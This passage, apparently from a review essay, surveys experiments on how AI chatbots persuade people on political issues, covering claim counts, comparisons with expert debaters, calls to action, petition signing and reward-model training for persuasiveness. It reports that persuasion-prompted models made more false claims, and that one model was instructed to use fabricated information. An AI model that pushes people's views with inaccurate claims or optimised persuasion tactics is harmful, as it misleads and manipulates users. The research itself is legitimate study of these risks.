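The concise condition is a more direct test of whether the number of facts matters. It halved the AI's words and cut the claims per conversation from 26.2 to 17.7, but did not detectably weaken the effect. If each claim added 0.30 points, removing 8.5 claims should have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points. After adjusting for initial belief, the researchers estimated that the concise AI did 2.7 points better than the baseline, with an interval from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 points better. The two studies covered different topics, conspiracy theories and policy issues, and counted claims differently. Still, this result is hard to reconcile with a fixed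 gain from every claim, and a few well-chosen facts may produce most of the effect.

Removing the facts also changed other parts of the AI's arguments. In place of evidence, the AI used far more stories and analogies, and appealed to sympathy for people such as the victims of 9/11. The condition without facts therefore tests stories and feelings against evidence and reasoning. Costello and colleagues describe what they removed as a bundle that included specific facts, citations and precise claims.

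They also cite a similar 2025 result from Hause Lin's team, whose AI canvassers became much less persuasive in Canadian and Polish elections when they could not use factual claims. But in both experiments, a model forbidden to use facts may have argued badly in other ways too, since it had to avoid much of what it would naturally say.

### Slowing the AI down to human speed

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with expert debaters and indirectly restricted the use of facts. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they tried to change people's views on UK policies by text message. They helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. The AI, which used the information prompt, still beat them by 6.0 points.

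The researchers then tried to narrow the gap by coaching debaters and restricting the AI. They gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view and what the AI would have said instead. They also made some AI systems write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. The table compares each group with the unrestricted AI in the same experiment. The debaters' claim counts are calculated from the reported increase of about 1.6 claims, or 54%, after coaching.

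| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per message | Claims per conversation | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | – |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | about 12 | 4.2 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | about 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | about 3 | 6.0 |

Restricting the AI removed its advantage over the coached debaters, leaving a difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). People also rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it. These ratings fell about twice as much as ratings of how well it understood them. These results fit the idea that AI's advantage comes from information.

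Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion. Each doubling of the number of claims goes with the same increase in persuasion, so later claims add less than earlier ones. The unrestricted AI made about three times as many claims as the restricted one (1.6 doublings) and was 4.2 points more persuasive, or about 2.6 points per doubling.

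The restricted AI tied with the coached debaters, although by that measure it should have beaten them by about 3.6 points, since it made more than twice as many claims. The debaters must have had some other advantage, perhaps a better choice of claims or a more natural manner. The restriction also changed the length of the messages and the wait between them, so claims alone don't account for the 4.2 points. A cleaner experiment would keep length and speed constant and change only the number of facts in the messages.

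In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts. But the persuaders chose their own tactics, and may have turned to stories when facts weren't working.

In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

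### Accuracy

Facts persuade partly because people take them to be true, but the most persuasive chatbots in the *Science* study were often less accurate. A language model with web search checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Accuracy fell when models received the information prompt:

| Model | Accurate claims with the information prompt | Accurate claims with other prompts |
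|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5 (second experiment) | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5 (third experiment) | 72% | 82% |

False claims might make a model more persuasive, or they might just be a side effect of making many claims. To find out, the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. The model was 0.73 points less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In conversations with ten claims each, that is one extra false claim in every four conversations. Even if each false claim added a full point of persuasion, the average gain would be only a quarter of a point.

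Comparing all the conditions gives better evidence. Those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. *How do AI models persuade?*, an account of the study by the UK AI Security Institute, which helped to run it, offers one explanation. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones and continue with weaker material.

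The study of debaters suggests that nothing in the conversation discourages false claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). False claims therefore seem no more persuasive than true ones, but they are easier to produce in large numbers. Training or prompting a model only to persuade does nothing to prevent it from making false claims once it has used the true ones.

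### The same prompt with newer models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the information prompt again with seven models released in 2025. Two experiments with 19,145 participants covered two American issues, a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants. The table shows how many percentage points each prompt added to the share of people who took the chatbot's side, compared with a control group.

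| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

Overall, the information prompt worked no better than a plain instruction to persuade. Chen and colleagues conclude that its effect depends on the model. The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with their standard errors, so the clearest result is that the prompt made OpenAI's models less persuasive. This contradicts the *Science* study, in which an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, was among the most persuasive with the same prompt.

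Newer models may already supply so many facts that telling them to supply more adds little. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused a persuasion prompt and 60 issue positions from the *Science* study with a newer model. The model made 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the original, though this was not a controlled comparison of models. This could explain why the instruction to supply more facts stopped helping, but not why it did harm.

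To look for other explanations, Chen and colleagues had one language model read small batches of conversations and propose reasons why some models and prompts did better than others. They merged the proposals into ten strategies. Another model rated how strongly each of 4,790 conversations used each strategy, from 1 to 5. The table shows how much more people's attitudes, measured on a five-point scale, moved towards the chatbot's position for each extra point in a strategy's rating.

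| Strategy | Association with attitude change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to action, such as "call your state representative this week" | 0.379 | 0.337 to 0.421 |
| Named sources, evidence and numbers | 0.007 | −0.013 to 0.026 |
| Hedging and acknowledging trade-offs | −0.117 | −0.152 to −0.082 |
| Challenging or rebutting the person | −0.334 | −0.365 to −0.303 |

Of the ten strategies, calls to action had the strongest association with persuasion. GPT-5 with the plain prompt used them far more than any other combination of model and prompt, and was also the most persuasive. Sources and numbers had no clear association with persuasion, even though the information prompt led models to use more of them.

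The researchers warn against reading these associations as causal effects, because a chatbot may change its strategy to suit how receptive the person is. It is more likely to suggest calling a representative once the person agrees with it, and more likely to keep rebutting someone who doesn't. Suppose that halfway through a conversation, 50 of 100 people have moved one point and the rest haven't moved. The chatbot then suggests an action to 40 of the first group and 10 of the second, and the suggestion has no effect. People who received a suggestion will still have moved 0.8 points on average, compared with 0.2 for those who didn't.

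The associations hardly changed when the researchers compared only conversations with the same model and prompt. Differences between models therefore don't explain the associations, but the reactions of individual people still could, and those are the main problem. To test whether calls to action persuade people, researchers would need to tell a random half of the chatbots to use them.

### Tailoring and back-and-forth

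Two features of conversation itself might make it persuasive. A chatbot can adapt its argument to the person, and people have to think in order to reply. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested both with GPT-4 in two experiments, one on immigration (1,862 people) and one on politics in schools (1,819). They predicted this order, from least to most persuasive:

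1. A single generic message
2. A single message tailored to the person's characteristics and views
3. A six-turn conversation in which the AI argued directly
4. A six-turn motivational interview, in which the AI encouraged people to find their own reasons to change

Most of the approaches moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither tailoring nor conversation clearly helped. The motivational interview, which the researchers expected to do best, was often the weakest. It was also the only approach in which the AI offered no arguments or information of its own.

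Argyle and colleagues also checked whether their prompts had changed more than intended. They computed embeddings of the full texts and of one-sentence summaries of each core argument. The full texts formed separate groups for each approach, while the summaries overlapped. So the prompts had changed the presentation but largely kept the same core argument. But a one-sentence summary leaves out most facts and examples, so this check would miss differences in how much evidence each approach used.

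Other studies have also found that tailoring arguments to the person adds little. In the *Science* study, giving models information about the person added 0.43 points on average, and no method of doing so added more than one point.

The evidence on conversation is less consistent. In the *Science* study, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved attitudes 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved attitudes 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.6. In a second experiment on conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues found that a single message tailored to the person's belief had about 79% of the effect of a conversation (95% interval 58% to 101%). A conversation probably helps when it leaves room for more relevant information. The motivational interviews showed that exchanging messages is not enough by itself.

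### Changing minds and getting people to act

A campaign may want signatures or donations more than agreement. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People who agreed had to enter their name and email address on a separate website.

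In the second of two experiments, the researchers randomly assigned eight strategies, most designed to prompt action. The table shows four of the eight.

| Strategy | Increase in the share who signed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All strategies combined | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | 20.6 |
| Information about the issue | 16.2 |

Information was among the best strategies for increasing support for the petition but the worst for getting people to sign it. It still worked well compared with no persuasion, and the best strategy beat it by only 7.5 points. The choice of strategy mattered more for changing attitudes, because the weakest strategies had almost no effect.

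A strategy's effect on attitudes did not correlate significantly with its effect on signing. The correlation was 0.18, but with only eight strategies the true value could easily be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the experiment does not show that the two effects are unrelated. The poor result for information is more convincing than the correlation, though it conflicts with earlier research on message design, in which the versions that changed attitudes most usually also changed behaviour most.

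The effects on attitudes came mainly from people who did not already support the petition, while the effects on signing came mainly from people who did. Facts can help convince an opponent, but a supporter who has not yet signed may need a reason to act now, which some facts may also provide. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with professional fundraisers, they told the AI to explain what a donation to Save the Children would achieve. The AI raised donations from a £1 bonus by 21 pence per person, and the fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

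### Training a persuader without learning a tactic

A record of conversations and attitude changes can help researchers find out which tactics work. They can also use it to train a more persuasive model without learning why the model succeeds.

For the *Science* study, the researchers used 56,283 conversations with known results to train a *reward model*, which predicts from part of a conversation how much the whole conversation will change the person's view. Before each reply, a chatbot drafted several answers and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method made open models 2.32 points more persuasive, with barely more claims. It made a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

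A reward model produces only a score, so it does not identify any tactic. Training a model to persuade is easier than explaining why arguments persuade, because the training does not require separating a tactic from the features that accompany it.

Collections of single arguments carry a similar risk. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained a small model on the public Anthropic collection of arguments. In an experiment with 835 people, this training made the model's texts 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive. The size of the gain needs confirmation, because GPT-4's arguments did no better than a neutral text in the same experiment, which conflicts with most other research.

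Hackenburg and colleagues published aggregated data and code from the *Science* study but kept the conversations private to protect participants. For the study of debaters, they also cited the risk that others could use transcripts with recorded outcomes to train persuasive models. They released 24 example conversations from that study and the measurements they had taken from the rest.

Withholding transcripts prevents other researchers from searching the conversations for features that nobody measured. They can still reanalyse the number of claims, but unmeasured features are the main reason to doubt that this number explains persuasion. One compromise is to publish the measured features with the attitude changes, and a separate set of transcripts without the attitude changes. Outsiders could then check how the researchers counted claims, but could not match a conversation to its result.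 Researchers who need transcripts linked to results could apply for supervised access.

These restrictions will slow misuse more than prevent it, because anyone who can pay enough participants can collect new data. The benefit of this kind of training varies, and for models their developers had already trained extensively, the reward model added only about 0.6 points on average. The gap between two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently was 3.5 points, so a developer's ordinary training can affect persuasiveness more than a deliberate attempt to increase it.
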